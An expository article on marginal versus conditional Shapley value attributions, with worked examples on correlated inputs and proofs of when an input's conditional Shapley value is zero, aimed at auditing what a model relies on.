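# Conditional Shapley values, uninformative inputs, and auditing what a model relies on

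## Shapley values and two ways to leave an input out

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to split the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. Machine-learning researchers now use it to split a prediction among the model's inputs. Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to repay. The average applicant scores 70, and one applicant scores 46. An attribution method divides this 24-point gap among the inputs, such as the applicant's income and existing debt. US lenders have a legal reason to want these attributions. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) points out that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision.

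Two versions of the Shapley value are in common use for this purpose, the marginal and the conditional. When inputs are correlated, one version can give an input a value of zero while the other gives it a non-zero value. This matters to anyone who wants to read a zero as "this input is irrelevant" and a non-zero value as "the model relies on this". The difference comes from how each version handles the inputs that are left out.

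### Coalitions and contributions

A coalition is a subset S of the players in a game, and a value function v gives each coalition a number v(S). Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company, where v(S) is the profit on a day when only the employees in S come to work. For a model, the players are the inputs, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. The contribution of input j to coalition S is the change in value when j joins, v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S).

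An input's contribution depends on which other inputs are already known. Suppose the loan model has three inputs: income, debt and years at the current address. With no inputs known, the score is the average, 70. It is 64 if only income is known, 58 if only debt is known, and 46 if both are known. Adding years at the address changes none of these scores. Income therefore contributes −6 if it is added first and −12 if debt is already known, and neither figure is more correct than the other as a measure of income's effect.

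Shapley's answer is a weighted average over every coalition S that does not contain j, where n is the number of inputs:

φ_j = Σ_S ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

For three inputs, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one, and 1/3 for the coalition of two. The Shapley value for income is −6/3 − 12/6 − 6/6 − 12/3 = −9. The same weights give −15 for debt and 0 for years at the address.

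The weights are easier to understand in the equivalent random-order form, which *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) presents alongside the formula. Suppose we reveal the inputs one at a time in a random order and record how much the output changes when j is revealed. The Shapley value of j is the average of that change over all n! orders, and the factor |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! counts the orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. Income comes before debt in half of all orders, so its value of −9 is midway between −6 and −12.

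### Four properties, all of them about v

The case for this particular average rests on four properties:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(all inputs) − v(no inputs). In the loan case, −9 − 15 + 0 = −24.
- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same contribution to every coalition containing neither of them get the same value.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.
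- Null player: an input that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero, as years at the address did.

The Shapley value is the only way of sharing out credit that has all four properties. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) restates this classical theorem for any value function. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which made the method popular in machine learning, reaches the same formula from a slightly different list of properties and calls efficiency "local accuracy".

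The theorem determines how to divide the credit once someone has chosen a value function v, but not which v to choose. Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness result meaningless for model explanation, because researchers build v in many ways and the results differ greatly. That seems too harsh, since a rule for the division is still useful, but they are right that citing the theorem does not justify any particular set of attributions. Different value functions suit different questions. For example, *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games* describes a variant that replaces the prediction with the model's uncertainty, so its Shapley values divide that uncertainty instead.

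The null-player property guarantees zero only for an input that leaves v unchanged in every coalition, and the analyst constructs v. This property is especially easy to over-read. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists it as "uninformativeness", a name that suggests a broader guarantee that any input carrying no information about the outcome will get zero.

### Filling the gaps

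The loan example used a score for "income alone", which an ordinary scoring model cannot produce because it is a function of three arguments and needs all three. Lundberg and Lee note that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values, so an analyst who wants v(S) for every S needs a rule for the missing inputs.

One option is to train a separate model for each coalition, as some older methods for regression do. Ten inputs would require 1,024 models, and Chen and colleagues also object that the result doesn't satisfactorily explain the original model. Researchers usually keep the original model and fill in values for the inputs left out.

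The simplest filler is a fixed baseline x′, such as a row of zeros or an average applicant. This gives v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest), where x_S is the applicant's values for the inputs in S and "rest" refers to the inputs outside S. The choice of baseline can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues write one linear model in two equivalent ways, coding male as 0 in the first and as 1 in the second. With a baseline of zeros, the credit for being male is 0 under the first coding and −10 under the second. Averaging over many fillers avoids dependence on a single reference row, but the analyst must then choose the distribution the fillers come from.

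The marginal value function takes them from the whole population:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

In practice, the analyst takes a background dataset, overwrites the columns in S with the applicant's values in every row, runs the model on each altered row and averages the outputs. Since the left-out inputs come from the same row, they keep their correlations with one another but lose their correlations with the known inputs. The resulting Shapley values equal the average of the fixed-baseline values computed using each row of the dataset as the baseline.

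The conditional value function takes the fillers only from cases that match what is known:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

If the applicant earns $200,000 a year and debt is left out, the marginal rule averages the model's output over the debts of all applicants, including students, while the conditional rule averages only over the debts of applicants who earn $200,000. The conditional average is much harder to estimate from data because few or no rows will match that income exactly.

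When the inputs are independent, the two rules agree. Both average f(x_S, x_rest) over possible values of x_rest. The marginal rule weights those values by the density p(x_rest), and the conditional rule weights them by p(x_rest | x_S). Independence makes the two densities equal for every S, so both rules give the same v(S) for every S and therefore the same Shapley values.

The two value functions can agree even when the inputs are dependent, although Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write that they agree only when the inputs are mutually independent. Let X1 be a standard Gaussian variable (mean 0, variance 1), and let a fair coin decide whether X2 equals X1 or −X1. The inputs are dependent because they always have the same absolute value. But knowing either one leaves the mean of the other at zero, and only the mean matters for a linear model, so the two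 rules give identical results. Independence guarantees agreement for every model, but a weaker condition is enough for some models.

### One prediction, two answers

A small example shows how much the two can differ. Let X1 and X2 be standard Gaussian inputs with correlation 0.6, and let the model be f(x) = x1, which ignores the second input. Suppose we want to explain the prediction at (1, 1), where the output is 1. The average output is 0, so the Shapley values of the two inputs must sum to 1.

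For jointly Gaussian inputs of this kind, the expected value of one given the other is the correlation times the other. That is the only fact the calculation needs, and only one coalition uses it:

| Known inputs | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two inputs there are two orders, each with weight one half. Under the marginal rule, x1 moves the output from 0 to 1 whether it comes first or second, and x2 never moves it:

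φ_1 = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1

φ_2 = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

Under the conditional rule x1 still contributes 1 when it comes first. When x2 comes first, however, learning that x2 = 1 already raises the expected output to 0.6, which leaves only 0.4 for x1:

φ_1 = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.7

φ_2 = ½(0.6 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.3

So the marginal values are (1, 0) and the conditional values are (0.7, 0.3). Both pairs add up to 1, as efficiency requires, and neither contains an arithmetic or sampling error. The second input has a conditional value of 0.3 because it provides evidence about x1 when x1 is hidden.

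Nothing depends on the particular numbers. Write ρ for the correlation and the conditional credit for the second input at any point (x1, x2) is

φ_2 = ½(ρx2 − 0) + ½(x1 − x1) = ρx2 / 2

That leaves φ_1 = x1 − ρx2/2. At the point (1, −1), where the model's output is still 1, x2 gets −0.3 even though the model doesn't use it, and x1 gets 1.3. The credit for x2 depends on its own value and its correlation with x1, but not on the value of x1.

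In a linear model, each input's marginal value is its coefficient times its distance from its own mean, so these values never mix inputs in this way. Lundberg and Lee give this formula for linear models under independence, and here it gives (1, 0). *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) makes the same comparison within the conditional definition: with independent Gaussian inputs, an attribution depends only on how far that input lies from its mean, while correlation changes how credit spreads across the inputs.

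### What people mean by "SHAP"

A published chart would probably label the number 0.3 a "SHAP value", but that label doesn't tell the reader which rule produced it. SHAP stands for SHapley Additive exPlanations, the name Lundberg and Lee gave to both their method and their software. They defined it with the conditional average. A few lines later, because that average is hard to compute, they assumed that the inputs were independent and replaced it with the marginal average. The code has differed from the definition ever since.

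Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that SHAP's approximation was right and its definition wrong, and warned against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average. They reasoned causally that to learn what an input does to the output, one sets that input by hand and leaves the others as they would have been. This cuts the input's statistical link to the others, so they keep their ordinary, unconditional distribution, which gives exactly the marginal value function. This is why the marginal kind is called "interventional" and the conditional kind "observational".

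The intervention here changes the numbers that enter the program, not the applicant. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead models interventions in the real world. Its value function follows causal relationships, so an input can earn credit indirectly, as education might by raising income. Chen and colleagues prefer "marginal" to "interventional" because of this ambiguity. But "marginal" is ambiguous too, since game theorists call v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) a "marginal contribution" under any value function.

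| Kind | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|
| Marginal | Interventional; off-manifold; random baseline (RBShap); "true to the model" |
| Conditional | Observational; on-manifold; conditional expectations Shapley (CES); "true to the data" |

The "manifold" is the region where real data lie. The marginal rule can create inputs outside it, by pairing a person's weight with a body mass index that nobody of that weight has. The last pair of names comes from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), which found uses for each kind. The names are handy as long as nobody reads them as a judgment about which kind is better.

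*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) follows Lundberg and Lee's definition and calls the conditional formulation standard. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, observes that popular implementations sample the missing inputs from their marginal distribution. These claims can both be right because the first is about the definition and the second is about the code.

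The SHAP package uses the marginal kind by default whenever the user supplies background data. KernelExplainer, its general-purpose tool, requires such data and, according to SHAP's documentation, simulates a missing input by substituting values from the background dataset. If that dataset has only one row, the result is the fixed-baseline rule. TreeExplainer, the tool for models built from decision trees, has had "auto" as its default setting since version 0.47. Its documentation introduces the choice of method with the words "SHAP values rely on conditional expectations", then says that "auto" selects the interventional method if there is a background dataset and a method called "tree-path-dependent" if there is none. cuML, a machine-learning library from NVIDIA's RAPIDS project, follows the same rule. The tree explainer in shapiq, another current package, uses path-dependent mode by default.

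The path-dependent method follows the applicant down each tree and, where a split involves a missing input, weights the branches by how many training cases went down each. Filom and colleagues show that this method estimates neither the conditional nor the marginal value function, even with very large datasets, although Chen and colleagues classify it as conditional. Filom and colleagues also built two decision trees that compute the same function but for which the method ranks the inputs differently. An analyst who leaves out one optional argument can therefore get a third kind of value that is still called a SHAP value.

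Users have to choose conditional values deliberately. According to SHAP's documentation, the Impute masker is the option for computing them for linear models. Gnasso points to shapr, a package with a broad range of conditional estimators.

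## What it can mean for an input to add no information

Under the null-player property, an input that adds nothing to any coalition gets a Shapley value of zero. People who say that an input "adds no information" may mean this, but they may also mean that the model ignores the input, that the other inputs already contain its information, or that it is unrelated to the outcome. Each of these can be true while the others are false. Critics who accuse Shapley values of crediting useless inputs do not always mean the same thing by "useless".

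### Four conditions

Write Y for the outcome, such as whether an applicant repays, f(X) for the model's output, and X_rest for all the inputs except X_j. Then input j is:

- Unused if f(x) = g(x_rest) for some function g and every possible x. Changing the input never changes the output.
- Redundant if Y is independent of X_j given X_rest. Someone who knows all the other inputs learns nothing more about the outcome from this one.
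- Unrelated if Y is independent of X_j. Someone who knows none of the other inputs learns nothing about the outcome from this one.
- Uninformative in every coalition if E[f(X) | X_S, X_j] = E[f(X) | X_S] for every subset S of the other inputs, from the empty set to all of them.

An analyst could establish from the program alone that an input is unused. Whether the input is redundant or unrelated depends only on the population. Whether it is uninformative in every coalition depends on both the program and the population, because this concerns the program's average output over real cases.

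### Information about the outcome and about the output

An input can carry information about f(X) and none about Y, or the reverse. Suppose a bank trains its model on too little data, and the model gives weight to the application number. The number has no bearing on repayment, so it is redundant and unrelated. But the score depends on it, so the model uses it, and it is informative about the score in at least one coalition. Now suppose the bank leaves debt out of its model, and debt is independent of the other inputs. Debt is then uninformative about the score in every coalition, however well it predicts repayment.

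The two kinds of information coincide, at least on average, when the model predicts as well as the inputs allow. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, write m(X) = E[Y | X] for the ideal prediction and use the identity

E[Y | X_S] = E[m(X) | X_S]

If f equals m, the conditional value function is both the expected output and the expected outcome given the inputs in S, because one can average the outcome in two stages, first given all the inputs and then over the inputs outside S. Trained models only approximate m, so conclusions about the outcome drawn from attributions for f are only as good as that approximation.

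Even when f equals m, the value function reflects only an average, while independence concerns the whole distribution. Reyero Lobo and colleagues borrow an example in which Y is normal with mean X1 and variance X2, and the two inputs are independent. X2 affects only the spread of the outcomes, so the ideal prediction is just X1. X2 is therefore unused by m and uninformative in every coalition, yet it is neither redundant nor unrelated. This cannot happen with a yes/no outcome, because the average is the probability of a yes, which determines the whole distribution. If f gives that probability exactly, an input that is uninformative in every coalition is also redundant and unrelated, and f does not depend on it where real cases occur.

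### Five cases

The table applies the four conditions to one input in each of five situations. The model makes the ideal prediction in all five, so bad training does not cause the disagreements.

| Input | Unused | Redundant | Unrelated | Uninformative in every coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored by the model but correlated with an input it uses | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One of two identical copies that the model averages | No | Yes | No | No |
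| One of two fair coins, where the outcome is their exclusive-or | No | No | Yes | No |
| A suppressor | No | No | Yes | No |
| Independent noise that the model ignores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first row is the earlier example with f(x) = x1 and a correlation of 0.6. Once x1 is known, x2 adds no information, but on its own x2 is evidence about x1 and so about the outcome.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives an example with two copies of the same input, where X2 = X1 and f(x) = (x1 + x2)/2. Each copy is redundant given the other. The model still uses both, because f(0, 0) is 0 and f(0, 2) is 1, although the combination (0, 2) never occurs in the data.

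The exclusive-or of two fair coin flips is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match. Seeing one coin leaves the odds even, so each coin alone gives no information about the outcome, but once one coin is known, the other determines the outcome.

A suppressor works in a similar way, by making another input easier to interpret. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. The glucose reading is 85 + 0.4C + 40Y plus noise with a standard deviation of 10, where C is the carbohydrate intake at breakfast and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes. C and Y are independent. After a light breakfast with C = 20, the formula predicts 93 for a healthy patient and 133 for a diabetic one, so a reading of 133 suggests diabetes. After a heavy breakfast with C = 100, it predicts 125 and 165, so the same reading suggests a healthy patient. A good model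 therefore uses C to interpret the glucose reading.

Some researchers want attribution methods to assign zero to suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) defines an important input as one that is statistically associated with the outcome, which means every unrelated input should get zero. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists popular methods that break this rule. The worry is that nonzero credit could mislead readers. In the breakfast example, high carbohydrate intake gets negative credit for diabetes, which a careless reader could take to mean that a large breakfast protects against the disease.

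However, the demand is too strong as a general rule for attributing predictions. Each coin in the exclusive-or is unrelated to the outcome on its own, so both would get zero, and nothing would account for the difference between an output of 1 and the average of ½, which violates efficiency. Martin and Haufe accept that looking at inputs one at a time misses such interactions. They propose keeping the coalitions but treating the other inputs in each coalition as set by intervention instead of observed, which requires knowing the causal structure. In any case, the suppressor is a poor candidate for a zero in an audit, because the model relies on it.

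### Strong and weak relevance

Researchers ran into the same ambiguity in the 1990s when they wanted to discard useless columns before training. In *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994) tried four definitions of relevance on one example and got three different answers. The example has five yes/no inputs. X4 is always the opposite of X2, X5 is always the opposite of X3, and the eight possible combinations are equally likely. The outcome is the exclusive-or of X1 and X2.

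If "relevant" means "not unrelated", none of the five inputs is relevant. If it means "not redundant", only X1 is, because X2 and X4 can replace each other. Only X1 is relevant under the definition based on whole Boolean formulas, too. Under the remaining definition, an input is relevant if knowing it changes the joint probability of the outcome and the other inputs. This makes all five relevant, even X3, which predicts only X5.

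John and colleagues replaced the single notion of relevance with two degrees, strong and weak. An input is strongly relevant if it is not redundant. It is weakly relevant if it is redundant but still adds information about the outcome when only some of the other inputs are known. Otherwise it is irrelevant, which is the counterpart, for the outcome, of being uninformative in every coalition. In their example, X1 is strongly relevant, X2 and X4 are weakly relevant, and X3 and X5 are irrelevant. The first two rows of the table show weakly relevant inputs, and most complaints that conditional Shapley values credit useless inputs are about inputs of this kind.

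An input can also be uninformative in every coalition without being independent of the other inputs. X3 has an exact mirror image in X5, but neither ever helps to predict Y, so X3 adds nothing to any coalition and its Shapley value is zero. The same would be true if X5 were only a noisy copy of X3. Reyero Lobo and colleagues are therefore too strict when they write that a Shapley value based on predictive performance is zero only for an input that is completely independent of the outcome and of all the other inputs.

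### The minimal axiom

Reyero Lobo and colleagues think redundancy is the right test. Their "minimal axiom" states that the importance of input j should be zero if and only if Y is independent of X_j given X_rest. They call it minimal because it determines only which inputs get zero and lets analysts choose how to assign the other values to suit their purpose. For example, floor area and number of rooms overlap as predictors of house prices. An analyst interested in unique contributions may want to reduce the credit for both, while one interested in predictive use may not, and the axiom permits either choice.

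They start from the widely shared idea that an input matters if predictions get worse without it. Removing a redundant input does not make the ideal predictor's predictions worse. They also want importance scores to connect with statistical tests. Existing tests of conditional independence control the rate of false discoveries, but the common practice of ranking inputs and keeping the top few does not. Finally, they object that when every correlated input gets some credit, the list of "important" inputs grows too long to be useful to a scientist.

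Conditional Shapley values fail the axiom. In one simulation, Reyero Lobo and colleagues generated 5,000 cases with ten correlated inputs, five of which determined the outcome, and compared twelve importance measures. Three measures were non-zero for the unneeded input whose results they highlight: the conditional Shapley value of predictive performance and two measures that estimate how well an input predicts on its own.

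The marginal version passes, but the proof concerns the ideal predictor m. Suppose that Y = m(X) + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of the inputs. Then an input is redundant exactly when m does not use it, and the marginal Shapley value of any input a model doesn't use is zero. The same equivalence holds for a yes/no outcome whose probability is a one-to-one function of m(X). Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that training tends to filter out redundant inputs, and their experiments with boosted trees, random forests and neural networks support this. That may be enough for someone studying nature through a model, but part of an auditor's job is to find out whether one particular model uses an input it could do without.

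The axiom also depends on the assumption that no input is an exact function of the others. Without that assumption, two identical inputs would both get zero importance, even though removing both could ruin the predictions. Exact dependence is common. As John and colleagues point out, programmers often code a four-valued attribute such as colour as four yes/no columns, and any three of these determine the fourth. All four are therefore redundant, and the axiom would give colour no importance. Reyero Lobo and colleagues advise removing repeated inputs first, or choosing one representative from each group.

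Near-copies satisfy the assumption but show a milder form of the problem. One measure that obeys the axiom is the increase in squared error when the ideal predictor loses an input. In a linear model, this increase equals the squared coefficient times the variance that remains in the input once the others are known. If two inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. Each input then gets about 2% of the importance it would have if they were independent, although the model's formula is the same.

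### Null importance

Raskutti and colleagues do not choose a single test. They ask analysts to state first what irrelevance would mean for the question at hand, and they call each such statement a "null importance". Formally, it says that some non-negative measure of relevance R_j equals zero. Five of their measures are:

- Functional: the largest change in f that results from changing x_j alone. Zero means that the input is unused.
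- Marginal: the mutual information between X_j and Y, a measure of dependence that is zero only under independence. Zero means that the input is unrelated.
- Conditional: the same quantity given X_rest. Zero means that the input is redundant.
- Risk-based: the increase in the lowest error that a given class of models can achieve when it loses the input.
- Causal: the largest change in the distribution of Y that anyone could bring about by setting X_j to a different value.

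An input can be redundant and still matter by the risk-based or causal measure. Let X1 be uniform between −1 and 1, and let X2 and Y both equal X1². X2 is redundant because X1 determines it, but a linear model predicts Y perfectly with X2 and badly without it, so X2 matters for linear models. For the causal measure, suppose that X determines M and M determines Y. X is redundant once M is known, but changing X would change Y.

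In their lemma, "unused" and "redundant" coincide under four conditions. The outcome must equal f(X), with no noise. The function f must be absolutely continuous in x_j, which is a form of smoothness. Given the other inputs, X_j must have a positive density across its range, and the other inputs must never determine X_j completely.

If f does not use X_j, the other inputs determine Y, so X_j adds no information. Conversely, if X_j is redundant, then for any fixed values of the other inputs, f must give the same output for every value X_j can take alongside them. Otherwise Y, which equals f(X), would vary with X_j. The conditions on X_j ensure that it can take a range of values when the other inputs are fixed. If X_j is an identical copy of another input, it can take only one value, so f's output cannot vary with it, and X_j can be redundant even though f uses it.

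An auditor can meet the no-noise condition by using the model's output as Y, since an ordinary scoring model always gives the same output for the same inputs. If the other conditions also hold, an input is redundant for the output exactly when the model ignores it on realistic cases. Even if X_j is redundant, f might still use it on combinations of inputs that never occur.

Raskutti and colleagues classified the inputs in ten simulated datasets, and their classifications match the first three rows of the table above. The classification of "redundant pairs" is only approximate. Each pair consists of an input and a copy with a little added noise, and the model averages the two. Because the noise affects the output, the copy adds a little information about the output that the original lacks. Redundancy is all-or-nothing, and real data will often come close to it without being exactly redundant.

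The framework also covers proxies if a protected attribute such as ethnicity replaces Y. Raskutti and colleagues express the absence of a proxy as the conditional null that X_j adds no information about the attribute once the other inputs are known. Testing this one column at a time is risky. If a dataset contains the applicant's postcode twice, each copy passes because the other holds the same information, even if postcode predicts ethnicity almost perfectly. To find out whether a column carries any information about the attribute, an auditor needs the marginal version of the null, which doesn't condition on the other inputs.

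### Inputs that play no part in one prediction

A rejected applicant usually wants to know about her own decision, and an input that the model uses for other people may play no part in it. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, define irrelevance for a single prediction. They consider sets of inputs that guarantee the prediction when held at their actual values, whatever values the other inputs take. An input is irrelevant to the prediction if it belongs to no minimal set of this kind, meaning one from which no input can be removed without losing the guarantee. Such an input also belongs to no minimal set of inputs whose values could be changed to alter the prediction. An input is unused exactly when it is irrelevant to every prediction.

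Their example is a model with 0/1 inputs that returns x2 if x1 = 1 and x3 if x1 = 0. For the case (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, and x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 together guarantee it. No other minimal set of inputs guarantees the output, so x3 is irrelevant. Its Shapley value is nevertheless 1/8. While x1 is unknown, the model might still return x3, so learning that x3 = 1 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 3/4 if nothing else is known, and from 1/4 to 1/2 if only x2 is known. Once x1 is known, x3 contributes nothing. Weighting the two increases by the Shapley weights for three inputs gives 1/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/8.

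Conversely, an input can belong to a minimal set and still have a Shapley value of zero. For the case (1, 1, 1), x1 belongs to a minimal set because x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 guarantee an output of 1. Its Shapley value is zero because it contributes +1/4 when only x2 is known and −1/4 when only x3 is known, and these contributions cancel.

An irrelevant input can even rank first. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use a model with four inputs that returns 1 only if x4 = 1 and exactly one of the other three is 0. When all four inputs are 1, the output is 0. The values of x1, x2 and x3 guarantee this whatever x4 is, and no smaller set does, so x4 is irrelevant. Yet x4 gets a Shapley value of 0.17, while the three relevant inputs get −0.12 each. This happens because x4 = 0 would have forced the output to 0, so learning that x4 = 1 makes an output of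 1 more likely until the other three values are all known. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such models exist for any number of inputs that is four or more. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree with the same defect.

The inputs in these results are independent and uniformly distributed, so correlation plays no role. The marginal and conditional values are therefore identical, and the objection applies equally to both. The proofs establish that such models exist, but Huang and Marques-Silva leave the question of how often real classifiers behave this way for further research.

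The result falls short of a refutation, because a Shapley value averages over states of partial knowledge, and x4 does change what one should expect in most of those states. But it is a serious problem for anyone who uses the ranking to tell people the reasons for a decision. If the four-input model decided on loans, with 0 meaning rejection, the applicant's letter could name x4 as the factor with the largest effect, even though no value of x4 would have changed the decision.

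## When a conditional Shapley value is zero

An input's conditional Shapley value is zero throughout a population if and only if the input is uninformative in every coalition. The "if" direction follows from applying the null-player property to the conditional value function. The "only if" direction needs a short proof and does not hold for single predictions, where an informative input can get a value of zero because contributions of opposite sign cancel.

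An input can have a nonzero conditional Shapley value even if it is redundant or unrelated to the target. If the model makes the ideal prediction, a redundant input contributes nothing when added to all the other inputs, and an unrelated input contributes nothing when added to the empty coalition. But the Shapley value averages contributions over all coalitions, and either kind of input can contribute to other coalitions.

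### Inputs that must get zero

The model's expected output given the inputs in S is v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S], which varies from case to case because the values X_S do. If input j is uninformative in every coalition, then v(S ∪ {j}) = v(S) for every S, except on a set of cases with probability zero. Every contribution of j is then zero, and so is their weighted average, the conditional Shapley value of j.

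The simplest input of this kind is one that the model ignores and that is independent of all the other inputs. Suppose f(x) = g(x_rest). Since X_j carries no information about the other inputs, even for someone who already knows some of them,

E[g(X_rest) | X_S, X_j] = E[g(X_rest) | X_S]

for every S, which is the required condition.

Here X_j has to be independent of the other inputs jointly, not just of each one separately. Let X2 and X3 be independent fair coins coded 0 and 1, let X1 be their exclusive-or, and let f(x) = x1. X3 is independent of X1 and of X2, but X2 and X3 together determine X1. Adding x3 to the coalition {x2} therefore moves the expected output from ½ to 0 or 1. This coalition has weight 1/6, and x3 gets a conditional Shapley value of −1/12 or 1/12. An auditor who checks correlations one pair at a time would miss this dependence.

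The inputs do not all have to be independent of one another for the result to hold, as John and colleagues' example with mirror-image inputs showed. If the inputs fall into two groups that are independent of each other, and the model uses only the first group, every input in the second group gets a conditional Shapley value of zero. For instance, if f(x) = x1 and X1 is independent of the pair (X2, X3), x2 gets zero even if X2 and X3 are correlated.

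An input can get zero even when it is closely tied to one that the model uses. In the earlier example, a fair coin decides whether X2 equals X1 or −X1. Let f(x) = x1. X2 reveals the size of the output but not its sign, so the expected output stays at zero and x2 correctly gets no credit. Now suppose a bank approves applicants whose score x1 is above 1, and an analyst explains the decision (1 for approval, 0 for rejection) instead of the score. About 16% of applicants pass. Among those with x2 = 2, half pass, because x1 is equally likely to be 2 or −2. For an approved applicant with x1 = x2 = 2, x2 now gets (0.5 − 0.16)/2 = 0.17. An input that gets zero for a score can therefore still get credit for a decision based on that score.

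A zero also does not show what the program does with combinations of inputs that never occur. Let f(x) = x1 + x2 − x3, where X2 and X3 are always equal and are independent of X1. The last two terms cancel in every real case, so x2 and x3 get conditional values of zero. But the program uses both inputs, and changing one without the other changes the output. The zero does show that, in real cases, the remaining inputs determine the output by themselves. This follows from the case where S contains every input except j, because v(S ∪ {j}) is then f(X).

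### The converse for a whole dataset

The converse is easiest to prove for explained-variance credit, the Shapley value of V(S) = Var(v(S)). Here V(S) is the variance in the model's output across the population that the inputs in S explain. The proof assumes only that the output has finite variance.

Let D = v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) be the change in the expected output when j joins S. Averaging v(S ∪ {j}) over the values that X_j can take, given X_S, returns v(S). So D averages to zero for each value of X_S, which makes it uncorrelated with v(S). The variance of v(S) + D is therefore the sum of the two variances:

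Var(v(S ∪ {j})) = Var(v(S)) + E[D²]

The contribution of j to S is thus E[D²], which cannot be negative. Since all the Shapley weights are positive, the weighted average is zero only if E[D²] is zero for every S. This means v(S ∪ {j}) = v(S) with probability 1 for every S, so j is uninformative in every coalition. Gnasso states the same equivalence for a value function that differs from V only by a constant.

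The result extends to local values, the ones that explain individual predictions. Because v(S) is the average of f(X) given X_S, the covariance of v(S) with f(X) equals the variance of v(S). The local Shapley value φ_j(X) is a weighted sum of differences v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S), so

Cov(φ_j(X), f(X)) = Σ_S weight(S) × (V(S ∪ {j}) − V(S))

The right-hand side is the explained-variance credit. If the local values are zero in almost every case, the covariance is zero, so the credit is zero and the input is uninformative in every coalition.

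We can check this with the earlier example, where f(x) = x1 and the correlation is 0.6. The local value of x2 was 0.3x2, and its covariance with the output is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Direct calculation gives the same credit. On its own, x2 explains 0.6² = 0.36 of the variance, and it explains nothing more once x1 is in the coalition, so its average contribution is (0.36 + 0)/2 = 0.18.

Analysts usually summarize local values over a dataset. The average absolute value, a common measure of importance, is zero only if the local values are zero in almost every case. The plain average cannot measure importance. Since v(S) has the same mean for every S, every input's conditional values average to zero over the population, however important the input is.

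### Explaining accuracy instead of the output

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduced SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), a widely used dataset-wide Shapley value. Its value function is the reduction in prediction error from using the inputs in S instead of always predicting the average output. With squared error, SAGE equals explained-variance credit if the model's own output replaces the outcome, or if the model makes the ideal prediction.

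For other models, the converse fails because an input can make predictions worse as well as better. Suppose a model's only input, X, has mean 0 and variance 1, the outcome equals X, and the model outputs 2X. Always predicting 0 gives a mean squared error of 1. The model's error is 2X − X = X, so its mean squared error is also 1. The input's SAGE value is therefore zero, even though the output depends entirely on it. An auditor who wants to know what drives a score should explain the variation in the score rather than the model's accuracy.

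SAGE has a stronger converse for a classifier that outputs the true probabilities. Covert and colleagues show that, with cross-entropy loss, the SAGE value of X_j is a weighted average of the mutual information between X_j and the outcome given each subset X_S of the other inputs. None of these terms can be negative, and each is zero only if X_j and the outcome are independent given X_S. So if the SAGE value is zero, X_j adds no information about any aspect of the outcome's distribution, whichever other inputs are known.

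Conditional Shapley values require conditional averages, which are hard to compute. In their experiments, Covert and colleagues drew the missing inputs from the marginal distribution instead, and they explain that this changes what the values mean. An attribute such as race can then get a value of zero even if the model depends on a correlated input such as a postcode. To interpret a SAGE value of zero, a reader therefore needs to know which distribution the software used.

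### A zero for one prediction

Consider f(x) = x1 + x2, where the inputs are standard Gaussian with a correlation of 0.5, and the case (1, 0.2). The contributions of x2 are:

| Coalition that x2 joins | Expected output before | Expected output after | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| x1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.3 |

When x2 is considered without x1, its value of 0.2 is slightly above average and raises the expected output. But among cases with x1 = 1, x2 averages 0.5, so a value of 0.2 is below average and lowers the expected output. The two coalitions have equal weight, so these effects cancel. x2 gets a Shapley value of exactly zero, and x1 gets all of the 1.2.

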